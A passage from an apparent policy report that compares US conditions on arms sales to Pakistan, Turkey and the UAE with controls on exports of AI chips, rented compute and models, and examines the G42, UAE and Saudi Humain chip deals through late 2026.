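| The partner fires it at a forbidden target | Only by a gap in the munitions count | Wreckage, such as the American missile fragments that India displayed in 2019 |

Rivals mostly want knowledge of how a weapon works, and an inventory cannot show whether that knowledge has leaked. Checks on AI chips have the same problem, because a chip can stay where the records place it while an outsider uses it from abroad. The clean record on Pakistan's F-16s therefore deserves less confidence than Egypt's refusal of the Su-35, since the jets meant for Egypt could be seen elsewhere.

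### Guarding an item and steering a state

The Bush administration wanted to protect the aircraft it sold to Pakistan. Hillen testified that it also wanted the sale to shape the choices of a country at a "strategic crossroads" and keep China from becoming Pakistan's closest military partner. From 2021 to 2024, more than 80 per cent of Pakistan's arms imports came from China, according to figures in IANS's *Pakistan serving as China's strategic defence gateway to Middle East, wider region* (2026). The aircraft seem to have stayed reasonably safe even as Pakistan moved closer to China, which is the strongest evidence that guarding weapons is easier than changing the buyer's alignment. An exclusivity condition would have ended the sale, as it did with the UAE.

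CLAWS also raises the possibility that each time the United States tightened its rules, it made Pakistan rely more on the JF-17, the fighter Pakistan builds with China. A protective condition leaves the partner free to buy elsewhere, and gives it a reason to if the condition is burdensome enough.

Enforcement poses a further difficulty that exclusivity conditions do not have. When Pakistan kept the assessors out, Washington could have stopped supporting the F-16s. But Pakistan would then have had little reason to keep the monitoring team on its bases, and the Americans would have lost their only regular view of the aircraft while Pakistan still had them. A partner can therefore threaten to end inspections if it is penalized. This may be part of why Washington answered the 2019 breach with a letter and no penalty, although it also wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

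The safest protections depended least on Pakistan's cooperation. Pakistan cannot pass on electronics that were never in the aircraft, and doing the upgrade work in Turkey kept a good deal of technical knowledge out of Pakistani workshops. Sherman's proposed part-by-part review would have made the aircraft less capable and perhaps harder to sell, but the protection would have lasted through the four years when nobody could inspect the bases.

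## How AI chips, cloud computing and models differ from weapons

China would need physical access to Pakistan's F-16s, or information from someone who knew them, to learn their secrets. But a Chinese company can remotely use an American AI chip in a foreign data centre. The record of arms sales is therefore a better guide to some AI exports than to others.

A partner country can get American AI mainly by buying chips and installing them at home, renting compute from a data centre that an American company runs, or paying for access to a model on its provider's servers. The table compares these options with the F-35 on the properties that determine how much leverage a supplier has and how long that leverage lasts.

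| | F-35 | Chips shipped abroad | Compute rented from a US-run data centre | Access to a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast can the supplier withdraw it? | New jets at once; the existing fleet shrinks over months or years | New chips at once; delivered chips not at all | At once | At once |
| Does it work without the supplier? | For a while | Yes, for years | No | No |
| How soon is it outdated? | After decades | After a few years | The provider renews the machines | After months, but the provider updates it |
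| How would misuse show? | Inventories, staff on the base | Location checks if someone moves a chip; customer records if someone rents it out | Billing records, unless the customer hides its identity | Records of queries, with the same weakness |
| Can China replace it? | Not easily | In part, and not in large numbers | Only with chips it needs at home | Mostly, with a lag of months |

### Chips after delivery

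Washington can stop a shipment of chips as easily as a shipment of jets, but after delivery it has much less to withhold. A fighter jet constantly uses up parts, while a data centre needs electricity, cooling and skilled staff, and most of its software is already installed. Some chips fail every year, and a cut-off would end the manufacturer's repairs and updates, but an operator with a stock of spares could keep most of its machines running for years.

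Nobody can switch the chips off from a distance. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has built software that reports where some of its chips are, but it stresses that the software is not a "kill switch", according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo by Tang and Tran (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. BIS has not tried to order data centres to remove their chips. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the agency's May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned buyers let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using and servicing their chips until further notice, without defining who qualifies.

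Chips go out of date much sooner than aircraft, which gives the supplier more leverage. Nvidia's H200 reached customers in 2024, and Tang and Tran write that American data centres were already decommissioning it by February 2026. A retired chip still works, so a government that only wants to run a translation service can keep using it. But a government that wants to train competitive models has to buy again every few years, which gives Washington repeated chances to refuse. In the earlier model of a conditional sale, this is like having part of the order always undelivered.

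### Diversion without movement

Nobody can fly a Pakistani F-16 from Beijing, but AI chips can be used from another country. A Chinese company could rent a thousand chips in Johor, in southern Malaysia. Its engineers could log in from Shenzhen, upload their code and data, and download the weights of a finished model a few weeks later. This would be diversion, even though no chip had crossed a border and an inspector who counted the chips would find every one of them.

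Supplying computing capacity over a network was generally legal until recently. BIS concluded in 2009 that it fell outside the export rules and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Tang and Tran describe the cloud as a "path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import chips, some of which have reportedly rented through intermediaries to hide their identities. Chinese developers came to rely on the cloud. Moonshot, the Chinese lab that makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all foreign compute, according to unnamed sources quoted by The Business Times in November 2026.

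The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the November 2026 rule on remote access, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it. The rule requires exporters to get a licence. A data centre also needs one if it starts to supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies after it receives the chips, even if it had nothing to do with the original export. BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule does not ban these rentals outright. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

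Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions". The threat concerns future shipments because Washington has no practical way to take back chips already delivered. It will therefore worry a growing cloud company much more than one that already has all the chips it wants.

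Under the rule, the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. A hedging state that hosts data centres therefore has to police them, though it signed no agreement to do so, and could lose trade unrelated to chips if it polices them badly. American officials have seldom threatened arms buyers with such broad penalties over a non-transfer condition.

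Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold of about 760 H200s applies to a single data centre, or to several that share work as one system. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 of these chips from each of ten unconnected operators, 7,000 in total, without putting any operator over the threshold. Training one large model across such scattered chips would be slow, and connecting them might turn them into a single system under the rule, but running a finished model for many users is easy to divide. Members of Tang and Tran's working group thought that if a company could split a job ten ways, officials might have to set the threshold ten times lower. Cloud companies would then have to examine many more customers, including university researchers and start-ups, and compare their accounts for signs of coordination.

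### Compute that an American company runs

Washington evidently trusts American operators more than foreign ones, since it exempted them from the new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. In return, they must file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), and they still need a licence to serve Chinese customers on a large scale.

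A company that rents out its own machines measures each customer's use to bill for it, and can reduce or end that use immediately. The customer keeps any results it has already downloaded, but no hardware. A partner that breaks a condition therefore loses nearly everything it was getting, whereas Turkey kept flying its F-16s through years of American sanctions.

But hedging states also know that a foreign company could cut off their access to cloud computing within hours, so they are unlikely to run their ministries on it. They may rent computing power for ordinary work and insist on owning the chips for anything they consider vital.

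Billing records show how much compute a customer used, but not necessarily who was behind the account or what the work was for. Tang and Tran's working group was wary of monitoring the work itself, because that would mean collecting far more data about lawful users.

A licence can limit who uses a chip exported to a data centre abroad, and the working group considered such limits "quite doable". The law is less clear when a foreigner logs in to a chip in the United States, because the chip has not been exported. The House has passed a Remote Access Security Act that would extend export control law to cloud services.

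### Checking where a chip is

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced closer oversight of how buyers around the world use its technology. Neoclouds outside the United States, which are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, will have to run a tool called Fleet Intelligence. It verifies the chips' identity and location for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia will also send inspectors to sites, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

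The location-tracking tool uses data that servers report about themselves and the time that signals take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A signal covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a thousandth of a second. If a trusted server sends a chip a question and gets a correctly signed reply within that time, the chip is at most about 100 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel there and back. Network traffic can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply sets a firm limit on the distance, while a slow one proves little. To fake a fast reply, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and leave another machine near the server to answer in the chip's place.

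CSET puts the accuracy of these checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Tang and Tran's group gave a figure of a few hundred miles for early prototypes. Either would usually be enough to show that a chip sold to the Gulf is in China, but a check accurate to 20 miles cannot distinguish Singapore from Johor, a large data centre hub across a narrow strait.

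Coverage is a bigger problem. The tool watches a little over 100,000 of the millions of chips Nvidia has sold, and in February its location feature seemed to work only on the Blackwell generation, the one after the H200's. Nvidia has not said when the new requirement will start. A chip that stops reporting may have been smuggled, or it may be broken or in storage. Tang and Tran's group therefore saw rough location data mainly as a way to decide which sites to visit first.

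Congress may make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, which negotiators were considering for the annual defence bill in November, would require a way to verify where exported chips are, and would accept site inspections, company statements or timing signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet the mandates, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but its November announcement weakens the industry's objection.

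The inspections in the Chip Security Act could be weak. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee text calls for "periodic" audits. An owner who knows the date of an audit can make sure the right chips are in place that day. American officials wanted staff living beside Pakistan's F-16s for much the same reason.

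Nvidia's checks also involve a conflict of interest that embassy inspections of weapons do not, because the company earns money from the buyers it is checking. It announced the requirement three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to the Senate about export controls. This does not mean the checks are a sham, but BIS will need to test some of the results itself.

### Chinese chips and the January 2026 rule

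American leverage over chip buyers depends on how well China could supply them instead. Tang and Tran judged in February that the H200 was still better than Huawei's Ascend chips, China's best, in software, in linking large numbers of chips, and in computing per unit of electricity. The gap narrows when engineers tune a whole system around the Chinese chips. Huawei's chips are good enough to serve a modern model to the public. In December DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, said that the Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported.

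China is short of AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Moonshot's dependence on rented foreign chips is consistent with a shortage. China will therefore probably not export many chips, though it could spare a few thousand for a government it wanted to please. That might be enough to make a hedging state's threat to switch suppliers plausible in Washington, regardless of its effect on the state's own AI industry.

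Washington has meanwhile begun to relieve China's shortage through the January 2026 rule, which eased exports of the H200 and similar or weaker chips. The conditions set by the Bureau of Industry and Security are demanding on paper:

- Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- Exports may not delay American orders.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.
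- The buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can audit the buyer's promises once the chips are in China. They cite an estimate that the cap would allow just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that researchers expected Chinese factories to make in 2026.

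The rule did not ease exports to Chinese companies outside China, and BIS still applies a presumption of denial to them. A Chinese company may therefore find it easier to get H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Jakarta. An American official who asks an Indonesian or Emirati company to turn away Chinese customers will have to explain this. The best answer is that the partner gets newer chips than China does, such as Blackwell, but that is a better reason to limit the quality of chips Chinese customers can use than to turn those customers away.

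Supporters of the sales hope to keep Chinese companies dependent on American designs, but Beijing has so far prevented much of that. It reportedly approves imports selectively, in some cases only if the buyer also takes Chinese chips, and Tang and Tran see the H200s as a stopgap for China while its own production grows. Pakistan and Turkey built up their own alternatives after the United States cut them off, whereas China is doing so while American supply is increasing. Neither cutting off supply nor selling more to maintain dependence is likely to work well on a government that has already decided to become self-sufficient.

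### Copied weights and hosted models

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte per weight, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A copied model works the same day on any suitable chips, whereas the wrecked helicopter at Abbottabad could at most have given Chinese engineers ideas for a future aircraft.

A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model's weights, and may not know that the copy exists, because its own file is still in place. The new owner can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The developer's only advantage is that the stolen model loses value as newer ones are released. If an American company keeps weights in a partner's country, the security of the building therefore matters more than any term about returning them.

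A company that offers only access to a model keeps the weights and can look for suspicious patterns in its customers' queries. A determined rival can still use a false identity. It can also collect the model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them. This technique, called distillation, transfers some of the original model's ability without copying the weights.

Companies can choose their customers largely because BIS has long held that no export occurs when a foreigner uses software on an American server but cannot download it, as Wiley Rein explains. The November rule narrowed that position for compute without abandoning it. OpenAI has blocked developers in China from using its models since July 2024. Anthropic went further in September 2025, barring companies more than half owned by firms from China and other countries it does not serve, wherever they operate. Its rule resembles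 the parent-company test for chip licences. It would bar a Chinese subsidiary in Dubai but could allow an Emirati firm with a Chinese minority shareholder.

Labs also restrict access to their strongest models by customer. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. In November it released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, is generally available, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. A supplier can hardly adjust a jet's capabilities this way. Saudi Arabia's F-35s will reportedly be less advanced than Israel's, but nobody can upgrade one Saudi squadron overnight for a single trusted purpose and undo the upgrade the next week.

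Model access gives Washington limited leverage because several Chinese labs publish the weights of close substitutes for anyone to download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. A ministry that lost its American accounts could download Kimi, which neither Washington nor Beijing could then take away, and run it on American chips it already owned. It could do most of its work with a model about as good as the American ones it had used in the summer.

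American models' three-month lead will grow if the November rule actually cuts Chinese labs off from foreign compute and Moonshot's releases slow down as the company expects. Losing access to American models would then hurt more, so Washington's leverage through models depends partly on its success in controlling chips. Large sales of H200s to China would weaken both the chip controls and that leverage.

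### Which goods fit the F-35 model

The F-35 gave Washington leverage because Turkey and the UAE wanted it, could not get an equal elsewhere and would have needed American support for as long as they flew it. The first two reasons also apply to advanced chips for now. A government that wants a large AI industry before Huawei can supply the chips for it has to deal with the United States, so chips are the AI good most likely to persuade a buyer to accept a demanding condition, such as not building with Huawei. Such a condition is also fairly easy to check, since thousands of Huawei's Ascend chips would need a building, a power supply and engineers from a Chinese vendor.

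Chips fail the third test. It makes sense to insist on conditions before each delivery, and to keep each delivery small enough that losing the next one would matter to the buyer. A country that received several years' supply at once would be in a stronger position than any F-35 buyer, because its hardware would keep working with little American help. If Huawei's output grows as fast as China intends, American leverage will also shrink in less time than a typical fighter programme lasts. An exclusivity condition meant to last thirty years therefore makes no sense for chips.

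Conditions are easier to enforce on rented compute than they were on the F-35, especially protective conditions, because the provider controls the machines and keeps the records. But hedging states will limit how much they rely on rented compute. Washington can expect firm control over whatever work a partner agrees to run on it, but not much influence over the rest of the partner's policy.

The United States cannot use access to its AI models alone to hold a partner to a promise not to use Chinese ones. Losing access would be too mild a penalty, and a breach would go unnoticed because an official could download a Chinese model in an evening. The exception is the few models that labs release only to chosen customers, which a partner worried about cyberattacks may value highly and cannot yet replace. Washington does not license access to these models, however, so it would need the companies'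 agreement to include them in a bargain.

Model weights that leave the developer's control fit none of the patterns in the arms record. Even a missile held by a militia is eventually fired or runs out of spare parts, but weights are not used up and need no parts. Anyone who lets a partner hold the weights of a strong model has to accept whatever that partner, and every later government in that country, chooses to do with them.

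## AI chip deals with the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia

In December 2021 the UAE suspended its purchase of the F-35 rather than accept American terms that included removing Huawei from its phone network. Two years later G42, the UAE's leading AI company, promised to remove Chinese equipment from its own systems to keep its access to American technology. Because that promise is now three years old, it is the best available test of such a condition in the AI trade. Saudi Arabia's AI company has made an easier promise, and Malaysia has agreed to police the American chips that pass through its territory.

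### G42's promise

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs the AI company G42, so a demand on it is close to a demand on the state. Huawei had helped build G42's infrastructure. According to *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan but heavily sourced report by Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, American officials at one point considered putting G42 on the Entity List, the list of foreign companies that American exporters need a licence to supply.

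Biden White House officials travelled to the UAE to tell Sheikh Tahnoon that his country had to choose between the United States and China for its AI industry, according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025). Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, reportedly told senior Emiratis "one strike and you're out".

In December 2023, weeks after the New York Times reported on its Chinese ties, G42 announced that it would replace its Chinese hardware suppliers with American ones (Fortune, 2023). "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times. Indonesia never made such a clear public statement about its Russian fighters.

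The reward was a $1.5 billion investment in G42 that Microsoft made in April 2024, after what it called "close consultation" with the US and UAE governments. The companies backed the deal with a binding agreement that gave both governments assurances about security, but they did not publish its text. Two months later Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the investment a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei, Fortune (2024) reported.

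G42 accepted a demand that the UAE had resisted for its phone network, for three reasons. It had to re-equip only its own data centres, not a national network. American firms sold the replacements, which they had not done for the phone network, and Nvidia chips and Microsoft's cloud were better than what G42 was giving up. G42 also could not have become a serious AI developer on the chips that Huawei could spare.

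### Where the equipment and the shares went

G42 removed the Huawei equipment, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* and a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*. No inspector has published a report, but Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to outside compliance checks, and Microsoft, with $1.5 billion at stake, had good reason to verify the removal.

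According to the same investigation, the CIA sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, in 2023 to judge whether Sheikh Tahnoon could be trusted with advanced American technology. Gannon grew close to both Sheikh Tahnoon and Peng. When American intelligence found a worrying link between G42 and China, Gannon reportedly dropped hints so that the Emiratis would know what to fix.

This was an efficient way to get a partner to comply and probably worked better than a formal list of demands would have. It also makes the result harder to trust, because a company that learns which of its links the Americans have found can cut those and keep the ones they missed. Gannon has since left the CIA and still travels to the UAE, where he helps connect American companies with Emirati officials.

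G42's promise to sell its holdings in Chinese companies is a clearer problem. Senate Banking Democrats cite a July 2024 Bloomberg report that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over G42's China fund, and accuse G42 of trying to obscure its ties to Beijing. Lunate reportedly belongs to the same group of businesses that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees. If so, the shares remained under his influence after the transfer.

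If Washington only wanted to keep the engineers who handle American chips apart from Chinese firms, the transfer may still have achieved that. American officials have never said publicly what they wanted.

G42's promise also bound only G42. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* advised American officials to ask what the Emirati government was doing to separate its other technology companies from China in AI, and to proceed with caution until they had an answer. Huawei stayed in the phone network and Lunate took the shares. A hedging state can meet a condition like this by having one company deal with the Americans while others go on dealing with China. The concession is real, because G42 is the company that matters most for AI, but the UAE is still hedging.

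### The missile allegation

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that American spy agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei and was then used to improve two Chinese air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and the PL-17 (summarised in Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*). Two sources told the Financial Times that the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight. American officials believed the technology would give Chinese pilots more time to target American fighters in a war over Taiwan.

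G42 rejected the report as "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent". The public evidence consists of a few unnamed people describing intelligence that was then three years old. They disagreed over whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use its technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law. It is also unclear what was transferred. FDD (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, described the transfer as reportedly including components for the missiles' targeting and flight systems, while the account in Middle East Eye mentions only software.

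The alleged transfer came before G42's promise, so it would not have broken that promise. According to The Week, the transfer helped set off the argument in Washington over whether to work more closely with the UAE on condition that it stopped working with China. This helps explain why Washington demanded the promise.

The G42 case also shows the limits of such a promise. Flight software, like the secrets of Pakistan's F-16s, can leak without showing up in an inventory, and American officials seem to have learned of this transfer only through espionage. If G42 did the same today, they might again learn of it late, or never.

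### From a cap to a licence for each sale

By the time the UAE's president visited Biden in September 2024, both governments wanted a new beginning, according to *The UAE's G42 Group* (Guzansky and Lavi, 2024). In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to set general terms for buyers like the UAE. Its diffusion rule sorted countries into three tiers. The closest allies could buy advanced chips without limit, countries such as China could buy none, and those in between, including the UAE, could buy up to a cap. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule was meant to give buyers access to the best chips and models if they accepted certain security measures.

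A cap on chip exports is a good source of leverage because it always leaves some chips undelivered. Critics, including Nvidia, argued that it would drive capped countries to Huawei. Neither view was tested, because the Trump administration abandoned the rule that set the caps on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of it and as the president began a tour of the Gulf.

During that tour the two governments announced a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies would run the data centres that received the rest. The plan included a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI and its partners.

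The four-to-one split was the most important protective condition in the agreement. Operators subject to American law would hold most of the chips, keep the customer records and be able to close accounts. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* notes that even the computing power from G42's own facility would go to American customers, who would use it or resell it.

The chips did not arrive at first because an older rule still required a licence for every sale to the Gulf, and officials disagreed about granting them. In October 2025 the United States approved billions of dollars' worth of chips for the UAE, but the first licence reportedly included none for G42, and some officials did not want G42 to receive any directly. In November the Commerce Department approved 35,000 Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. G42's allocation was about a third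 of its yearly share under the May plan.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. The buyers had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the licences limited Chinese companies' remote access to the data centres. The Commerce Department also reportedly held back until the UAE began to deliver on its promised investments in the United States. Washington thus used some of its leverage to obtain investment, which had nothing to do with security.

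G42 made further concessions in February 2026, when it built monitoring to American specifications into its data centres and published an "Assurance Compute Framework" as part of a State Department programme to protect the AI supply chain. Senate Banking Democrats object that this lets a company with G42's history help write the standards that will govern its own purchases. The Next Web observes that each concession got G42 only a temporary permission. Temporary permissions suit a supplier that wants to keep its leverage, but they frustrate the buyer. By July only a "first batch" of chips had reached G42.

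### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS ended most of this bargaining with a rule published in the Federal Register. The rule moved the UAE into a group of countries with privileged access, alongside long-standing allies, and listed who in the UAE could receive advanced AI chips without a licence.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Exemption for other sensitive goods, such as some military items | When the approval ends |
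|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | No date |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No date |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | No, but BIS "intends to favorably review" applications | No | Not applicable |
| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | Only if BIS approves them | Only if BIS approves them | Not applicable |

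A company that wants to join the list applies to BIS, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. Congress has no role in the decision. BIS classed the rule as "not significant" for regulatory purposes and expected it to spare exporters about 50 licence applications a year, saving $950 in paperwork. Fifty applications could still cover a large number of chips, since the November approval for G42 alone covered 35,000.

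BIS gave several reasons. It said the UAE had worked with the United States for decades against Iran and its allied militias, and had played "a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. It also said the UAE was the largest American trading partner in the Middle East and had invested more than $1 trillion in the United States. BIS praised the UAE's controls on sensitive trade and noted that an American export control officer works there.

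None of the rule's terms restricts the UAE's dealings with China, though a footnote about the Nuclear Suppliers Group mentions the country. The rule also leaves out G42's promise to stay away from Huawei, so G42 would not automatically lose its approval if it went back to Huawei. BIS could choose to remove G42 from the list.

The rule also took the UAE out of the group of countries that raise missile-proliferation concerns, less than nine months after the Financial Times published its allegation. The allegation has limited bearing on this change, because the restrictions that BIS lifted cover missile projects inside the UAE, and G42 would still break American law if it sent controlled American technology on to China. But BIS did not address the allegation, as it might have been expected to do.

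### What the rule gave away

Just Security's analysts wrote that the administration had given the UAE everything it asked for and got no visible concession on China or Russia. They worried that the limits on Chinese remote access, which were conditions of the export licences, would end for any buyer that no longer needed a licence. They also worried that model weights stored in the Gulf would be harder to protect, because American officials would have less legal authority over the buildings there.

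In November BIS largely addressed the first concern, a gap that had been open since July. The July approvals do not override the separate controls on how a buyer uses American technology, and Morrison Foerster describes the November rule on remote access as one of those controls. G42 should therefore need a licence before it supplies large amounts of compute to a Chinese company, even though it can buy the chips freely.

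Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, defended the July change at the Aspen Security Forum and said it would strengthen AI security. Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reports that Al Kaissi called some of the criticism inaccurate. Core42 is one of the main beneficiaries, so this is advocacy, but the argument has some merit, because a short list of approved buyers is easier to monitor than an open market and most of the buyers on the list are American.

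The administration's supporters also argued that the UAE had come under Iranian fire while backing an American war, and that treating such a partner with suspicion may leave the US with fewer partners next time. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) describes the rule as a boost to relations with an ally increasingly important to American strategy towards Iran. Rewarding wartime help is reasonable, but a supplier that uses AI chips as the reward has fewer left to offer in return for limits on China.

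### The deadline of 6 April 2027

The rule left one source of pressure on G42. Its approval and Core42's expire automatically on 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it. (The law firm Skadden gives 10 April in Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, but the rule itself has the 6th.)

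The rule does not define "American company." Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, but no sale has followed.

The condition that Americans own most of G42 has no counterpart in US arms sales. Washington asked Turkey to give up a missile system and the UAE to change its phone network, but it never asked an arms buyer to hand over control of a national champion. American ownership would put G42 under closer US oversight and make a return to Huawei very unlikely. Sheikh Tahnoon might still be chairman and hold a large minority stake, however, and "mostly owned" does not specify who would vote the shares or manage the company. If the sale changes control only on paper, it will raise the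 same doubt as the transfer of the China fund.

The deadline's effect depends on how many chips G42 buys before then. G42 can buy freely for nearly nine months, with no cap. By Just Security's figures, 35,000 Blackwell chips fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts, so a gigawatt would take about 350,000. If G42 could install that many by April, losing its approval for a few years would do it little harm.

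The UAE almost certainly can't build data centres fast enough to make full use of its new status before the deadline. Connecting a 100-megawatt data centre there took about 22 months on average before the war, and Iranian strikes have since disrupted ports, raised insurance costs and put Amazon's data centres in the country out of service. Just Security's analysts calculate that a six-month delay, a 10 per cent rise in construction costs and an insurance premium of 0.5 per cent a year would be enough to make a data centre in the UAE less profitable than one in the United States. The UAE gained its new status because of the war, but the war has also slowed the construction it needs to use that status. This is lucky for Washington, since G42 will probably still need a lot of chips when the deadline comes.

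### The stake in World Liberty Financial

Many of the rule's opponents think the UAE got its terms through the president's family. On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump took office, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the cryptocurrency firm that the Trump family founded with the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. According to a Wall Street Journal report that the Senate Democrats cite, Trump family entities received at least $187 million up front and Witkoff's family at least $31 million. Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel joined World Liberty's board.

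In May 2025 MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon also controls, used World Liberty's digital dollar to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. World Liberty earns interest on the reserves behind that currency. Bloomberg estimated that, at 4 per cent, $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year, about $30 million of it for the Trump family. Trump announced the plan for 500,000 chips in Abu Dhabi two weeks after the Binance deal became public.

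The Senate Democrats list ten later decisions that helped the UAE and say these raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. The White House has denied any conflict of interest, and Trump's sons run the family businesses. Nobody has published evidence that an official traded a licence for the investment.

Several items on the list are weak evidence that the UAE bought favours. The end of the diffusion rule helped dozens of countries. Saudi Arabia's Humain got the same number of chips as G42 in November 2025, on the same terms, without any known stake in the Trump family's business. G42 also waited six months after the May announcement for its first approval, and some officials were trying to exclude it altogether, which is hard to explain as a simple purchase of favours.

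The July rule raised the UAE's status but not Saudi Arabia's, and one sentence in it singled out the UAE firm MGX for favourable treatment without giving a reason. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testify about the rule, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The UAE's part in the Iran war could account for the upgrade, but not for the sentence about MGX.

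Even if the investment won no favours, it weakens the conditions on G42. An Emirati official who believes that the US president's family has a stake in good relations will think punishment for a breach less likely. The official must also wonder whether a later administration will cancel everything that looks tainted, even if G42 complies. In the earlier model of a conditional sale, both considerations make the partner more likely to break the conditions.

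### Whether G42's promises held

G42's chief executive publicly accepted the US condition that the company remove its Huawei equipment. G42 could realistically have kept the equipment, since its systems already ran on it. By every available account the company removed it, and nobody has reported its return in three years. Washington withheld chips while it had doubts and released them in small batches as G42 met its requests. The removal condition has held so far, which is a better result than Washington got from the UAE over the phone network.

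The promise about Chinese holdings was kept in form but probably not in substance. The security terms of November 2025 cannot be assessed, because they applied to a first batch of chips for about eight months before the July rule made further licences unnecessary.

Not everyone in Washington trusts the result. "I don't think the UAE is going to be loyal to the US," a former senior official told Middle East Eye after the November approvals, adding that the Saudis might be "a little better". Loyalty is too much to ask of a hedging state, and G42 never promised it. But G42 complied while it was asking for something large that it did not yet have. It has had what it asked for since July, and has it at least until April, so its earlier compliance is weaker evidence of how it will behave now.

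### Saudi Arabia and Humain

The Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, owns Humain, which started in May 2025. Humain plans 1.9 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034. It once announced that it would take 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, an average of 200,000 a year. Washington approved 35,000 in November 2025, about a sixth of that yearly average, and at least some of them arrived in December.

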